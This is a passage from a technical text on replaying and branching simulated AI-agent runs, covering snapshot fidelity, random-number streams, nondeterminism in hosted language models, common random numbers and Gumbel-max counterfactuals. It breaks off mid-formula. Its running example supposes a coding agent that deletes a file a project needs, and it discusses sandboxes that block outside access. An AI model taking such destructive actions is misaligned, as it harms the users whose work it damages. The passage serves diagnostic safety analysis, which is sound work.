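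Game emulators show how easily someone can leave out a random stream. Much Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which emulates the console in software. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, but the emulator adds a source of chance. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the emulator by default has a 25% chance at each frame of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the previous action. The designers added this because agents could otherwise succeed by finding one fixed sequence of moves, without learning robust play.

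Since version 0.7.0, the emulator's save function has let the analyst include or omit the random number generator (Farama Foundation, *ALE Release Notes*, 2026). If the analyst omits it, restoring the save returns the player, the enemies and the score to their earlier state, but the repeated actions fall on different frames. Two continuations from the same saved moment can then diverge even if the agent makes the same choices in both.

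Software built on the emulator can obscure this option. The Python package plangym has a setting for whether to save the generator, and its documentation warns that leaving the generator out makes the environment random. But in the published code, the main Atari class stores the setting and never passes it to the save function, so changing it appears to have no effect. Users may not notice, because the package also turns off the repeated actions by default.

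Even a complete save can cause trouble if loading it also removes it. *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017) describes an older mechanism that put each save on a stack and removed it after the user loaded it. An analyst who loaded twice to compare two branches would have started the second branch from an earlier save.

An emulator's snapshot also leaves out anything stored outside the emulator. The Atari agent's last four frames are stored in the code that connects the emulator to the agent, and a recurrent agent's memory is stored in the agent's own program. A run may use several random streams too. NVIDIA's library for training language models saves four, one each for Python, the numerical package NumPy, the machine-learning package PyTorch and the graphics processor.

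A restore can fail without an error message if the program keeps using cached data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had this problem with AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps that Min and colleagues used. They copied the saved database files back into place, but the running program had already loaded the databases into memory and kept using those. They noticed only because they compared a fingerprint of the data in use with one from the snapshot. After they cleared the cached databases, all 25 restored copies matched. They didn't test AppWorld's own save and load functions.

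Forking a program that is talking to a language model over the internet leaves the copy with half of a connection, and the copy may wait forever for a lock held by a thread that the fork didn't copy. DeltaBox avoids this by giving all such connections to a separate program that it never rewinds.

### Identical snapshots that continued differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also measured how often restored runs repeat the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent calls tools to fill hidden slots in a grid. The benchmark can make tool calls fail at random, at a rate the experimenter sets. A fixed program with the correct answers, rather than a language model, made the calls and retried any that failed, up to ten times per slot. The program always responded to the same events in the same way, so any difference between two runs had to come from the simulator.

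With random failures switched off, the snapshots appeared to restore without error. Each saved state was restored five times, the hashes of the copies were compared, and all 144 checks passed. The check also caught all 45 single-field changes made to some snapshots to test whether it could detect an error.

They then switched the failures on and took 24 states from six subject areas, two task sizes and two points in the run. For each state, they let the original run continue without interruption. They also started a new process with the same seed, loaded the snapshot and let that continue. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which the runs differed:

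| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original run and a fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and prefix re-execution with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and restored snapshot with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Original run and restored snapshot with the stream's position | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored snapshots with one another, same seed | 0 | 0 |

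The benchmark draws the next number from a random stream shared by the whole process to decide whether a tool fails. Suppose the original run had used 40 numbers when the experimenters took the snapshot. The original run then continues with the 41st, while the restored run, in a newly seeded process, starts again with the first. Every field in the snapshot was correct, but none recorded the position in the stream. A wiki for Spherical, a small game engine, similarly explains that restoring a generator's state resumes the sequence, while seeding starts it from the beginning. Prefix re-execution gave the correct result because the repeated calls used up the same 40 numbers.

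Comparing the five copies with one another didn't reveal the fault because they all had the same seed and started from its first random number. They therefore had the same tool failures and agreed with one another in all 24 states, often on a continuation that differed from the original. Such a comparison tests whether the restore procedure gives the same result each time. To test whether the result is right, the analyst needs the original run's own continuation or one from a state rebuilt by prefix re-execution. In an earlier experiment without seeds, the fault was visible because the five copies disagreed among themselves in 17 and 22 of the 24 states.

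The shared seed had almost no other effect. If two runs use unrelated random numbers and a failure rate of 0.05, the probability that they agree on whether a given call fails is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$. The continuations lasted about seven calls on average, and $0.905^7$ is about 0.50, so roughly half would differ on at least one call. Using the lengths of the individual runs, Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated numbers would make 45% of the runs differ at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. Of the restored runs, 38% differed at the lower rate and 83% at the higher one.

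Every run got the same final grade as the original, because the fixed program retried failed calls and a failure only made the run longer. An analyst who compared only grades would have missed the fault and reported perfect replay. A language model might change its plan after a failed call, but nobody has measured whether these differences alter a model's behaviour.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp added the comparison among seeded copies, and the separate seed for each state, after seeing results from a version that used one seed throughout. That version had produced even more differences, 18 and 24. The late additions are a reason for caution about the exact rates, which would also change with the length of the runs. They give little reason to doubt the fault itself, because restoring the stream's position removed every difference.

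The benchmark's design made the fault likely because everything in the process drew random numbers from one stream. The Arcade Learning Environment once had a similar arrangement, but it has kept its random numbers separate since version 0.5.0. Machado and colleagues note that an agent's own random choices should therefore no longer affect the repeated actions.

### What a replay certificate proves

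Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers who explain an agent's behaviour by its history to publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original. They looked at several existing methods that restart agents partway through a run, including DoVer, and found no replay certificate for any of them.

A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If restored runs agree with the original at a true rate $p$, the probability of 24 agreements in a row is $p^{24}$. The usual 95% interval excludes values of $p$ that would make this probability less than 2.5%, so its lower end is

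$$p = 0.025^{1/24} \approx 0.86.$$

So 24 agreements out of 24 are compatible with a procedure that fails about one time in seven. (An analyst who wants only a lower bound can use 5% in place of 2.5%, which gives 88%.) Raising the lower end to 99% would take about 370 agreements without a failure. Even the 86% holds only if the states are a random sample of those that matter, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose theirs to cover a grid of conditions.

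A certificate also depends on the policy that produced the test runs. If that policy never reads the clock, the runs will agree whether or not the snapshot includes the clock. The policy should therefore use the same tools as the agent under study. The analyst should also damage a snapshot on purpose, for example by leaving out a stream's position, to check that the comparison detects the damage.

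### Exact replay or the same probabilities

Whether a restored run has to match the original step by step depends on the question. Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the restored version of the state $s_t$, and $\tau(s, \omega)$ the continuation from state $s$ with random inputs $\omega$. Exact replay means that

$$\tau(\hat{s}_t, \omega) = \tau(s_t, \omega).$$

Agreement in distribution is weaker. It requires only that each possible continuation has the same probability from both states:

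$$P(\tau \mid \hat{s}_t) = P(\tau \mid s_t).$$

The analyst needs exact replay to answer the counterfactual question of whether the coding agent would have deleted the file in that same run if the error message had been absent. Without exact replay, the agent might keep the file in the new branch because a tool happened to work this time, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the change to the missing message. Agreement in distribution is enough to estimate how often the agent deletes the file from this moment, with and without the message, but the analyst must then run many continuations of each version with fresh random numbers.

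The faulty AgentCE-Bench snapshots were useless for the counterfactual question, but they could still be used for the question about frequency, because the missing position changed which calls failed but not the probability that a call would fail. Each restored copy would need its own seed. Five copies with the same seed give the same continuation five times, so an analyst who counted them as five observations would be far too confident. Leaving out a file or part of the agent's memory would make the answer to either question unreliable, because it would change the probabilities.

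One mismatch disproves exact replay, but checking agreement in distribution takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend choosing a measure, such as the share of runs that succeed, and deciding in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. The analyst then has to show that the difference lies within that margin, because failing to find a difference in a few runs proves little.

### Language models at temperature 0

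A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same output, but hosted models, which run on a company's servers, often produce different outputs anyway.

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. A language model adds many terms, and a graphics processor divides this work into pieces. How it divides the work can depend on the batch, the group of requests from different customers that the server processes together.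 *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives this explanation, citing work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

A tiny rounding difference usually has no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. An agent may therefore run a different command and leave its environment in a different state. In effect, the other customers' requests are part of the executable state, and the analyst can't save or restore them.

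Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite Atil and colleagues (2024), who found that answers at temperature 0 aren't reproducible in general, and Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that they change with the batch size and the hardware when the model calculates with 16-bit numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran a small test in which they sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model. None of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched, while all 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. The hosted test isn't evidence about temperature 0, because it used temperature 1.0 and the provider promised only to try to respect the seed. The replies also lacked the field that identifies the provider's system, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't rule out that the provider had ignored the seed.

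The analyst doesn't need to query the model again for the part of the run before the branch, because the log already contains its replies. Shah's software records each reply and reuses it when reconstructing the earlier moment. Regenerating the replies would soon cause the run to diverge from the original. In the hosted test, 52 of 56 regenerated calls came after the run had already diverged, which left about one call per run to compare.

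After the branch, the model has to produce new text. If its weights are available, the analyst can run it on a separate machine, one request at a time and with a fixed seed. Shah reports that a local model replays exactly under these conditions. This is slow, and impossible with models that companies offer only as a service. A company could also write its software so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the size of the batch, though this would usually make it slower. Calculating with more digits helps less, because rounding would decide between two tokens less often but still could.

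With most hosted models, the analyst can only measure how often the model repeats its recorded action. Shah's software reports this rate, although the paper gives no figure for a real model. If the rate is below 100%, the analyst has to ask how often each outcome occurs and repeat each continuation many times. Shah notes that some of the newest models don't accept a temperature setting, so setting it to 0 may not be an option.

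### What no rewind undoes

A snapshot saves only the state inside the simulator's boundary, which may be less than the analyst expects. DeltaBox, for example, runs many branches inside one virtual machine, where they share the core of the operating system and all files outside the project's folder. If the agent writes a note outside that folder in one branch, the note is still there in the next.

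DeltaBox does not undo changes the agent made outside the machine. Dong and colleagues distinguish requests that the software can safely repeat, such as downloading a package, from those that change something elsewhere, such as writing to a remote database. Suppose the coding agent emailed a colleague before it deleted the file. If the analyst loads a snapshot from before the email, the message disappears from the agent's outbox, but the colleague still has it. In the new branch the agent may send a second email, and the colleague's reply to the first may arrive during the experiment. The branches then affect one another, so a difference between them may not come from the analyst's intervention. Prefix re-execution makes this worse if the email is part of the prefix, because it sends the email again each time the analyst returns to the later moment.

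It is safest to keep such services inside the simulator. Shah uses imitation tools that give reproducible results, and excludes real tools with side effects from the method's scope. An imitation mail server keeps sent messages in the world state, so the snapshot can include them. The sandbox should also block every other route to the outside, or at least log each attempt so that the analyst can discard branches that reached the outside.

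Dong and colleagues mention three mechanisms outside the sandbox that can help if the agent has to use a real service. The service can hold changes in a transaction and cancel it if the branch ends. The software can delay outgoing messages until the analyst has decided which branch to keep, although the agent will get no replies until then. The software can also compensate for an action with a second one, such as refunding a payment. This doesn't restore the earlier state, because the payment and the refund both stay on the account, and an agent that reads the account in the next branch will find them.

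## Fixing and changing the random seed

An analyst who can restore a run, including the state of its random number generators, can also control the randomness in what follows. Continuing the run many times from the same point, each time with a new seed, shows how much the outcome varies from there. If the analyst instead keeps the random numbers the same and changes something else, any difference between the two runs comes from that change. People call both procedures "setting the seed", even though only the second keeps the random numbers fixed.

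Take the coding agent whose twelfth command deletes a file the project needs. If it deletes the file in 97 of 100 continuations with new seeds, the analyst can start changing parts of its situation to find out what causes the deletion. If it deletes the file in only 3, the log recorded a rare choice.

### Whose luck to change

A simulated run usually has at least three sources of chance, and each should have its own seed:

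| Source of chance | In a maze | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The layout, drawn once at the start | Where the walls and the reward are | Which project and which bug the task contains |
| Later events in the environment | Where a wandering enemy moves | Whether a tool fails |
| The agent's own sampling | Which of several likely actions it takes | Which word it writes next |

Changing one of these and holding the others fixed shows where the variation comes from. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of runs. The analyst makes ten layouts and runs the agent 20 times on each, changing only the seed for its sampling. If it fails every time on two layouts and never on the other eight, the analyst should look for what those two have in common. If it fails about four times on every layout, the failures come from the agent's sampling. The overall failure rate is the same in both cases, so it can't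 tell them apart. (The seed used in training is a different matter, because changing it produces a different agent.)

Many simulators use a single seed for both the layout and the later events. To keep a maze but change what happens in it, the analyst has to build the maze and then reseed. Giving the agent and the environment the same seed is a mistake when both use the same kind of generator, because both then draw the same sequence. The agent might turn left exactly when the enemy does, even though nothing in the maze connects their moves.

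### Pairing two runs

Let $Y^{(0)}$ be the outcome of a run left alone and $Y^{(1)}$ the outcome after an intervention, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average of $Y^{(1)} - Y^{(0)}$ over $M$ pairs of runs estimates the effect of the intervention. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y^{(1)}) + \mathrm{Var}(Y^{(0)}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(0)})\Big).$$

The covariance between the outcomes of two runs is zero when their random numbers are independent. If the two runs in a pair use the same random numbers, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the covariance is positive and the estimate of the difference between them becomes more precise without extra runs. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) traces this method, called common random numbers, back to simulations of the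 1950s.

Suppose both versions succeed half the time. Each variance is then $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the bracket is 0.5 for independent runs. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$ and the bracket shrinks to $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. The analyst therefore needs a fifth as many runs. For a standard error of two percentage points, that means 250 correlated pairs instead of 1,250 independent ones.

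Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used shared random numbers to compare language models on the same questions in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. They also prove that sharing helps in some simple cases with one-word answers, for instance when the two models are similar enough. The method should suit experiments that compare an agent before and after a small edit to its inbox, because these are also two similar systems, but the study didn't test agents.

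Sharing random numbers leaves the average effect unchanged, but it changes any measure of how the two outcomes are related. In the example above, a correlation of 0.8 means that the intervention changes the outcome in 10% of pairs, half of them for the better and half for the worse. With independent random numbers, the outcomes differ in 50% of pairs. The average effect is zero in both cases. If an analyst reports that "the edit changed the outcome in half the runs", most of those changes may be due to chance. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a related problem in contests where a judge picks the better of two models' answers. With more than two models, shared and independent random numbers can produce different rankings of the models, even with infinitely many samples.

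### How a shared seed falls out of step

Reusing a seed gives both runs the same sequence of random numbers, but the runs may use those numbers for different things. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain the problem with a toy model of an infection that doesn't spread from person to person. For each person in turn, the program draws a random number to determine whether they catch the infection and, if they do, draws another for the incubation time.

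Suppose each person has a 50% risk, and a vaccine lowers person 1's risk to 20%. The numbers below are made up to show what can happen with one seed:

| Draw | Value | Without the vaccine | With the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | Person 1 catches it (0.40 < 0.50) | Person 1 escapes (0.40 > 0.20) |
| Second | 0.15 | Person 1's incubation time | Person 2 catches it (0.15 < 0.50) |
| Third | 0.70 | Person 2 escapes (0.70 > 0.50) | Person 2's incubation time |

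It looks as if vaccinating person 1 made person 2 ill. In fact, the vaccine removed the draw for person 1's incubation time, so person 2's infection test got the second number instead of the third. Buffalo and colleagues treat the position of person 2's number in the stream as a variable of its own, $K_2$. If $I_1$ is 1 when person 1 catches the infection and 0 otherwise, then

$$K_2 = 2 + I_1.$$

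This position has no biological meaning, but it depends on $I_1$, so the programmer has accidentally added a causal path from person 1's infection to person 2's.

The same thing happens in an agent's world. Suppose two wandering enemies in a maze draw their moves from one random stream, and an analyst removes the first to see whether the agent was avoiding it. The second enemy now gets the numbers that used to go to the first and takes a new route, and the agent may turn back because of that route. Similarly, an analyst might delete an error message from a coding agent's conversation, and the agent might then skip one tool call. If every call draws a number that determines whether it fails, all the later failures land on different calls.

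Language models have a similar problem. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use the reply "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." To find out how the model would have continued after "purple", we can give it the opening with "blue" changed to "purple" and let it write the rest. But the original run had already used random numbers to write the opening, and a new request with the same seed starts from the first number again, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs did. Chatzi and colleagues' program saves the state of the generator at every token, so the new continuation can use the same random numbers that the original run used at each position.

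Buffalo and colleagues stress that when the random numbers shift between versions of the simulation, each version still produces its outcomes with the right probabilities, so averages over many independent seeds remain valid. The average difference between the versions is also still correct, but it is less precise because the covariance between their outcomes may fall to zero or even become negative. If the covariance is negative, sharing the seed is worse than not sharing it. Comparisons of individual runs suffer most, because a difference between two runs may come from the shifted numbers.

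To check for drift, an analyst can make a change that does nothing except use up extra random numbers. In the infection model, this could be a vaccine with zero effect whose code still draws a number for each recipient. If the outcomes differ from those of the unchanged run, the two runs are using the same random numbers for different events. Matching outcomes don't rule this out, because the shifted numbers may happen to produce the same result. A more direct check is to log what the program uses each draw for and find the first line where the two runs' logs differ.

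### Tying each draw to its event

Modellers have long reduced the problem by giving each class of events its own stream. With one stream for tool failures and another for the agent's words, an extra word no longer changes which tools fail. But an extra tool call still shifts all the later tool failures. Buffalo and colleagues propose to get rid of the order of draws altogether:

$$U_e = g(s, \text{event}_e).$$

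$U_e$ is the random number for event $e$, $s$ is the seed, and $g$ is a counter-based generator, a function that scrambles its inputs into a number that looks random. Unlike an ordinary generator, it has no internal state that changes with every draw, so the same seed and event name always give the same number, whatever the program did before. In the infection model, the number for "infection, person 2" would be the same with or without the vaccine. If person 1 stays healthy, the program doesn't generate the number for "incubation, person 1", and the other numbers stay the same. Buffalo and colleagues cite speed measurements for two such generators. Philox takes about twice as long as the widely used Mersenne Twister, and Threefry is about 5% faster, though building the event names takes extra time.

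An event's name has to include the attempt number. In AgentCE-Bench, the benchmark with random tool failures that Pakhomov and Nijkamp used, a program retried each failed call up to ten times. If the name contained only the tool and its inputs, every retry would get the same random number and fail again. The name should leave out anything that the intervention can change indirectly, such as the number of files in the project. Otherwise, a single new file would change the random number for every later event. Things that appear during a run also need stable names. If an agent starts helper agents and the program numbers them in order of creation, one extra helper renumbers all the later ones. Naming each helper after the agent that started it and its place among that agent's helpers prevents this.

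The analyst has to decide which events in two runs count as the same, because software cannot. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees an infectious nurse at a clinic in one run. In the other run, that nurse is away and an equally infectious colleague takes the appointment. If the random number is assigned to the appointment, it stays the same with either nurse. If it is assigned to the pair of people, it changes with the nurse, and the question of what would have happened in "the same" encounter has no answer. Assigning it to the appointment makes sense if the model already includes every difference between the nurses that matters, while assigning it to the pair allows for differences that the model leaves out.

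An analyst faces the same choice with a coding agent. Suppose the agent's fifth call in the original run was a search that failed. After an edit to the bug report, the agent runs the tests on its fifth call and searches on its sixth. If the random number behind the failure is tied to the fifth call, the tests now fail, as they would in a brief network outage. If it is tied to the first search for that phrase, the search fails again, as it would if the search tool couldn't handle the phrase. The simulator's failure rate doesn't show which is right. For text, Chatzi and colleagues tie the random numbers to each token's position, so one extra word in an agent's second message would change the random number used for every later token in the run. Tying the numbers to the message as well as the position within it would confine the change to that message.

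### How many runs this saves

Klein and colleagues built a disease simulator called Starsim that keeps draws in step. It gives each type of decision its own stream, moves that stream forward by a fixed amount at each time step, and gives each simulated person a fixed place in the list of draws. They compared it with a version that used one generator for everything. Both versions reused the same seeds for the runs with and without a health programme, so the savings come from keeping the draws in step, over and above reusing the seed:

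| Health programme and outcome | Comparison | Reduction in runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe bleeding after birth: mothers' deaths | 10% of mothers covered | 38-fold |
| | 90% covered | 3-fold |
| Vaccine: infections | 5% of people covered | More than 10-fold |
| | 90% covered | About 20% |
| Circumcision against HIV: infections prevented | After 5 years | 24-fold |
| | After 20 years | 2.3-fold |
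| | After 50 years | 1.4-fold |

Pairing saves the most runs when the programme changes little. Suppose each outcome is either success or failure, an intervention lowers the success rate by $d$, and the pairing is so good that no failure turns into a success. The difference within a pair is then $-1$ in a share $d$ of the pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is $d(1-d)$. If the success rate falls from 50% to 45%, the variance is 0.0475, compared with 0.4975 with independent seeds, which is a tenfold saving. If it falls from 50% to 10%, the variance is 0.24 compared with 0.34, and the saving is only 1.4-fold. The larger saving is also the more useful one, because small effects need the most runs.

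The HIV results suggest that the benefit will also fade in long runs. After a few years, the programme had affected only some of the simulated people, but after 50 years it had affected most of them, directly or indirectly. Similarly, an agent that takes one different action may soon be in a part of the maze, or of the project, where few of the events from its original run occur. The developers made these measurements on their own software, and they simulated diseases rather than trained agents, so the ratios won't carry over, but the pattern should because it follows from the variance formula.

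### Same probabilities, different choices

Even if every draw goes to the right event, whether the agent would have done the same thing depends on the code that turns probabilities into an action. Suppose an agent has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it chose the second. If an edit to what it sees had changed the probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, whether it would still have chosen the second action with the same draws depends on that code.

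One common way to choose is inverse-CDF sampling, named after the cumulative distribution function, the running total of the probabilities. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each action and as long as that action's probability. It then draws a single number $u$ and takes the action whose interval contains it:

| Action | Interval before the edit | Interval after the edit |
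|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Second | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Third | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

Since the agent chose the second action, $u$ was between 0.5 and 0.8. With the same $u$ after the edit, the agent repeats the second action only if $u$ is below 0.6, which has probability $0.1/0.3 = 1/3$. Otherwise it takes the third. A fresh draw would give the second action 30% of the time, so reusing $u$ makes the agent only slightly more likely to repeat it.

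Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate number $u_i$ for each action, converts it to $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and takes the action with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$. This also selects each action with exactly its probability $p_i$. An equivalent way to see it is as a race in which action $i$ finishes at time $-\log(u_i)/p_i$ and the earliest wins, so likelier actions tend to finish sooner. If we write $p'$ for the probabilities after the edit and keep the same $u_i$, the probability that the second action wins both races is

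$$\frac{1}{1 + \max\!\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}, \frac{p'_1}{p'_2}\right) + \max\!\left(\frac{p_3}{p_2}, \frac{p'_3}{p'_2}\right)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac53 + \frac43} = \frac14.$$

The second action had a 0.3 probability of winning the first race. If it won, it wins the second with probability $0.25/0.3 = 5/6$. So the same agent, with the same probabilities before and after, keeps its choice one time in three with one sampler and five times in six with the other.

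The result also depends on the order in which the program lists the actions. If the second action is last, inverse-CDF sampling gives it the interval from 0.7 to 1 both before and after the edit, so the agent always keeps it. Other sampling rules with the same probabilities would make the agent always switch. As with the two programs that chose differently on sand and grass, runs with fresh random numbers can't show which rule the program uses.

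Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, brought this problem into reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the second outcome occurred, inverse-CDF sampling in the listed order with the same random number always gives the third outcome under the intervention. This is odd because the intervention made the third outcome less likely and left the second's probability unchanged. Swapping the last two outcomes in the list gives the outcome originally listed fourth instead.

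To rule out such results, they propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ occurred, it can change to outcome $j$ only if the intervention multiplied the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. In the three-action example, the factors are 0.6, 1 and 2, so an agent that chose the second action may switch to the third but never to the first. Gumbel-max sampling always meets this condition. Inverse-CDF sampling in the listed order meets it in the three-action example but violates it in the four-outcome example.

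Chatzi and colleagues applied Gumbel-max sampling to language models, treating each token as an action. They took replies to 2,000 questions from two small open models, changed one word in each reply in two different ways, and had the model rewrite what followed. The new text stayed closer to the original reply when they reused the original random numbers than when they drew fresh ones. They also tried inverse-CDF sampling with one of the models. Reusing the numbers again kept the text closer to the original, but not as close as with Gumbel-max. In one story, they renamed Captain Lyra as Captain Maeve. The next sentence stayed the same, but the captain soon wished for a lost love who wasn't in the original. Since the random numbers were the same, the new name must have altered the model's probabilities enough to change the plot, although how much of the plot changed also depends on the sampler.

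One way to choose between samplers is to use the one the agent actually ran with. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that PyTorch, a software library used to run many language models, uses Gumbel-max in its default sampler. If an agent used that sampler and the analyst saved its random numbers, replaying them after a change shows what the same program would have done. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the Gumbel numbers, changes the model's input and reuses the numbers to generate altered versions of students' writing. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) show how to sample values that could have produced the model's text if nobody saved the original numbers. Their method must assume Gumbel-max sampling. They defend this assumption by citing its long use in models of human choice, but grant that other rules are possible.

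Replaying the real sampler gives a true answer about the whole program, but it may not be the answer the analyst wants. Two companies could run the same network with different samplers. The agent's policy would be identical, but "it would have deleted the file anyway" could be true of one copy and false of the other. Stability is not always the right requirement either. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that it must be justified by knowledge of the particular application, and that it sometimes allows the kind of result it was meant to exclude. Many language-model agents choose only among the most probable tokens, and with that restriction even Gumbel-max no longer guarantees stability.

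Keeping the randomness of both the agent and its environment fixed is harder still. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) had a language model configure a simulated mobile-phone network, and asked what would have happened if the user had worded the request differently. The method reused the model's own Gumbel numbers but had to estimate the network's random inputs from its recorded behaviour. Measured against a run of the network with the new request and the old seed, its predictions of data speed had about half the average error of a fresh run (0.15 against 0.28), and its predictions of delay about a third less (0.35 against 0.52). When the new request changes the number of phones, the old seed may supply its random numbers to different events than before, as can happen with any seed.

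The choice of sampler matters less when an edit changes the probabilities greatly. Suppose the coding agent has a 99% chance of deleting the file, and removing the error message lowers this to 2%. With any sampler, the agent deletes the file in both versions at most 2% of the time. So given that the agent did delete the file, the chance that it would have done so without the message is at most $0.02/0.99$, or about 2%.

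## Branching a run after altering the world or the agent's history

Suppose the coding agent deletes the file in 97 of 100 continuations with new seeds, so luck isn't the explanation. The analyst suspects that an error message the agent received after its ninth command contributed. To test this, the analyst restores the run to the moment before the twelfth command and starts new branches from that snapshot, removing the message from the conversation in some and leaving it in the others. If the agent deletes the file in nearly all of the unaltered branches but few of the altered ones, the message contributed to the deletion.

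The analyst needs the unaltered branches even though the log already records what happened with the message in place. If the snapshot is imperfect, the restored agent may behave differently from the original, and an analyst who compared the altered branch with the log would wrongly attribute that difference to the edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that when both branches split from one restored copy, the contrast between them is valid because they share any fault in the copy. An analyst who loads the snapshot separately for each branch has to check that the two copies are identical. To establish that either branch resembles the original run, the analyst also needs a replay certificate.

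The timing of the edit also matters. After reading the error message, the agent may have written "the settings file is corrupt" and run two more commands on that assumption. Removing the message just before the twelfth command leaves that statement and both commands in place. To include these consequences in the message's measured effect, an analyst has to branch right after the ninth command, before the agent reads the message.

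### Pushing an agent across a corridor

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* uses a mid-run edit to find out where an agent keeps information. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which arm of a T-maze holds the reward, with grass meaning left and sand meaning right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight by the time it reaches the junction. Agent a has a recurrent memory that could carry the information, while agent b has no memory and chooses based only on what it sees at that step.

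Both agents nearly always find the reward. Agent b does this by walking along the left side after grass and the right side after sand, so its position records which tile it saw. Agent a also walks on the side of the correct arm, because that is the shortest route. So we can't tell from the log whether an agent is remembering the tile or just following the wall.

The experimenters let the agent walk three steps and then, in half of the runs, pushed it to the opposite wall. These are the estimated probabilities that it ended in the correct arm:

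| Tile and push | Agent a (memory) | Agent b (no memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The estimates again include one imaginary run per outcome. If each combination had 250 runs, an estimate of 0.004 means agent b never reached the correct arm after sand and a push, and 0.107 means it reached that arm about 26 times after grass and a push.

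Delétang and colleagues conclude that an agent that returns to its original side must be using internal memory, while one that carries on has stored the information in its position. The conclusion about a returning agent holds only if the agent could not have left a record anywhere outside itself other than in its position. That is plausible in an empty corridor, but a coding agent that resumes its plan after the analyst deletes its conversation may have read the plan from a notes file.

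An agent that carries on after a push might also be confused. Confusion can't explain agent b's behaviour, because agent b has no memory and what it sees at the right wall is exactly what it sees there in an ordinary sand run. An agent with a memory, however, would remember grass while walking along the wall that has always gone with sand. This state is off-support, so the network may respond to it arbitrarily even if the memory still holds the tile. If agent a had failed to return, the experimenters therefore couldn't have concluded that it had stored the information in its position.

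A regular pattern of failures identified the floor-following agent earlier, but it is weaker evidence here. Agent b went to the arm nearest its new wall in about 90% of the runs after grass and all of those after sand, but an agent that remembers the tile could follow the wall just as regularly. The analyst could force the agent to the opposite wall and back, to see whether the disturbance alone disrupts its behavior. The analyst could also leave the agent where it is and load the memory from a run with the other tile, which is possible because the snapshot stores the memory separately from the world. If the agent then changes arms, its choice depends on what it remembers.

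### How a door affects the reward

Besides measuring the effect of changing one variable, as with the push, an analyst may want to know how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. In another experiment from the same paper, a room contains a key and a door with a reward behind it. The door is open in some runs and closed in others, and the agent needs the key to open a closed door. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. Agent B collects the key whether the door is open or closed, while agent A nearly always collects it when the door is closed and about half the time when it is open.

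The experimenters test whether the door ($D$, closed or open) affects the reward ($R$, 1 or 0) through the agent's decision to collect the key ($K$, yes or no). When they decide whether agent A gets the key, it gets the reward 97.9% of the time with the key and 49.7% without it. The key looks useless in the agent's unaltered runs, where the rates are 97.4% with the key and 98.9% without it, because the agent leaves the key behind mainly when the door is open.

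To estimate the effect along the path from door to key to reward, Delétang and colleagues combine these rates with the agent's response to the door:

$$f(D = d) = \sum_k P(R = 1 \mid do(K = k))\, P(K = k \mid do(D = d)).$$

Agent A collects the key with probability 0.998 if the door is closed and 0.513 if it is open, which gives

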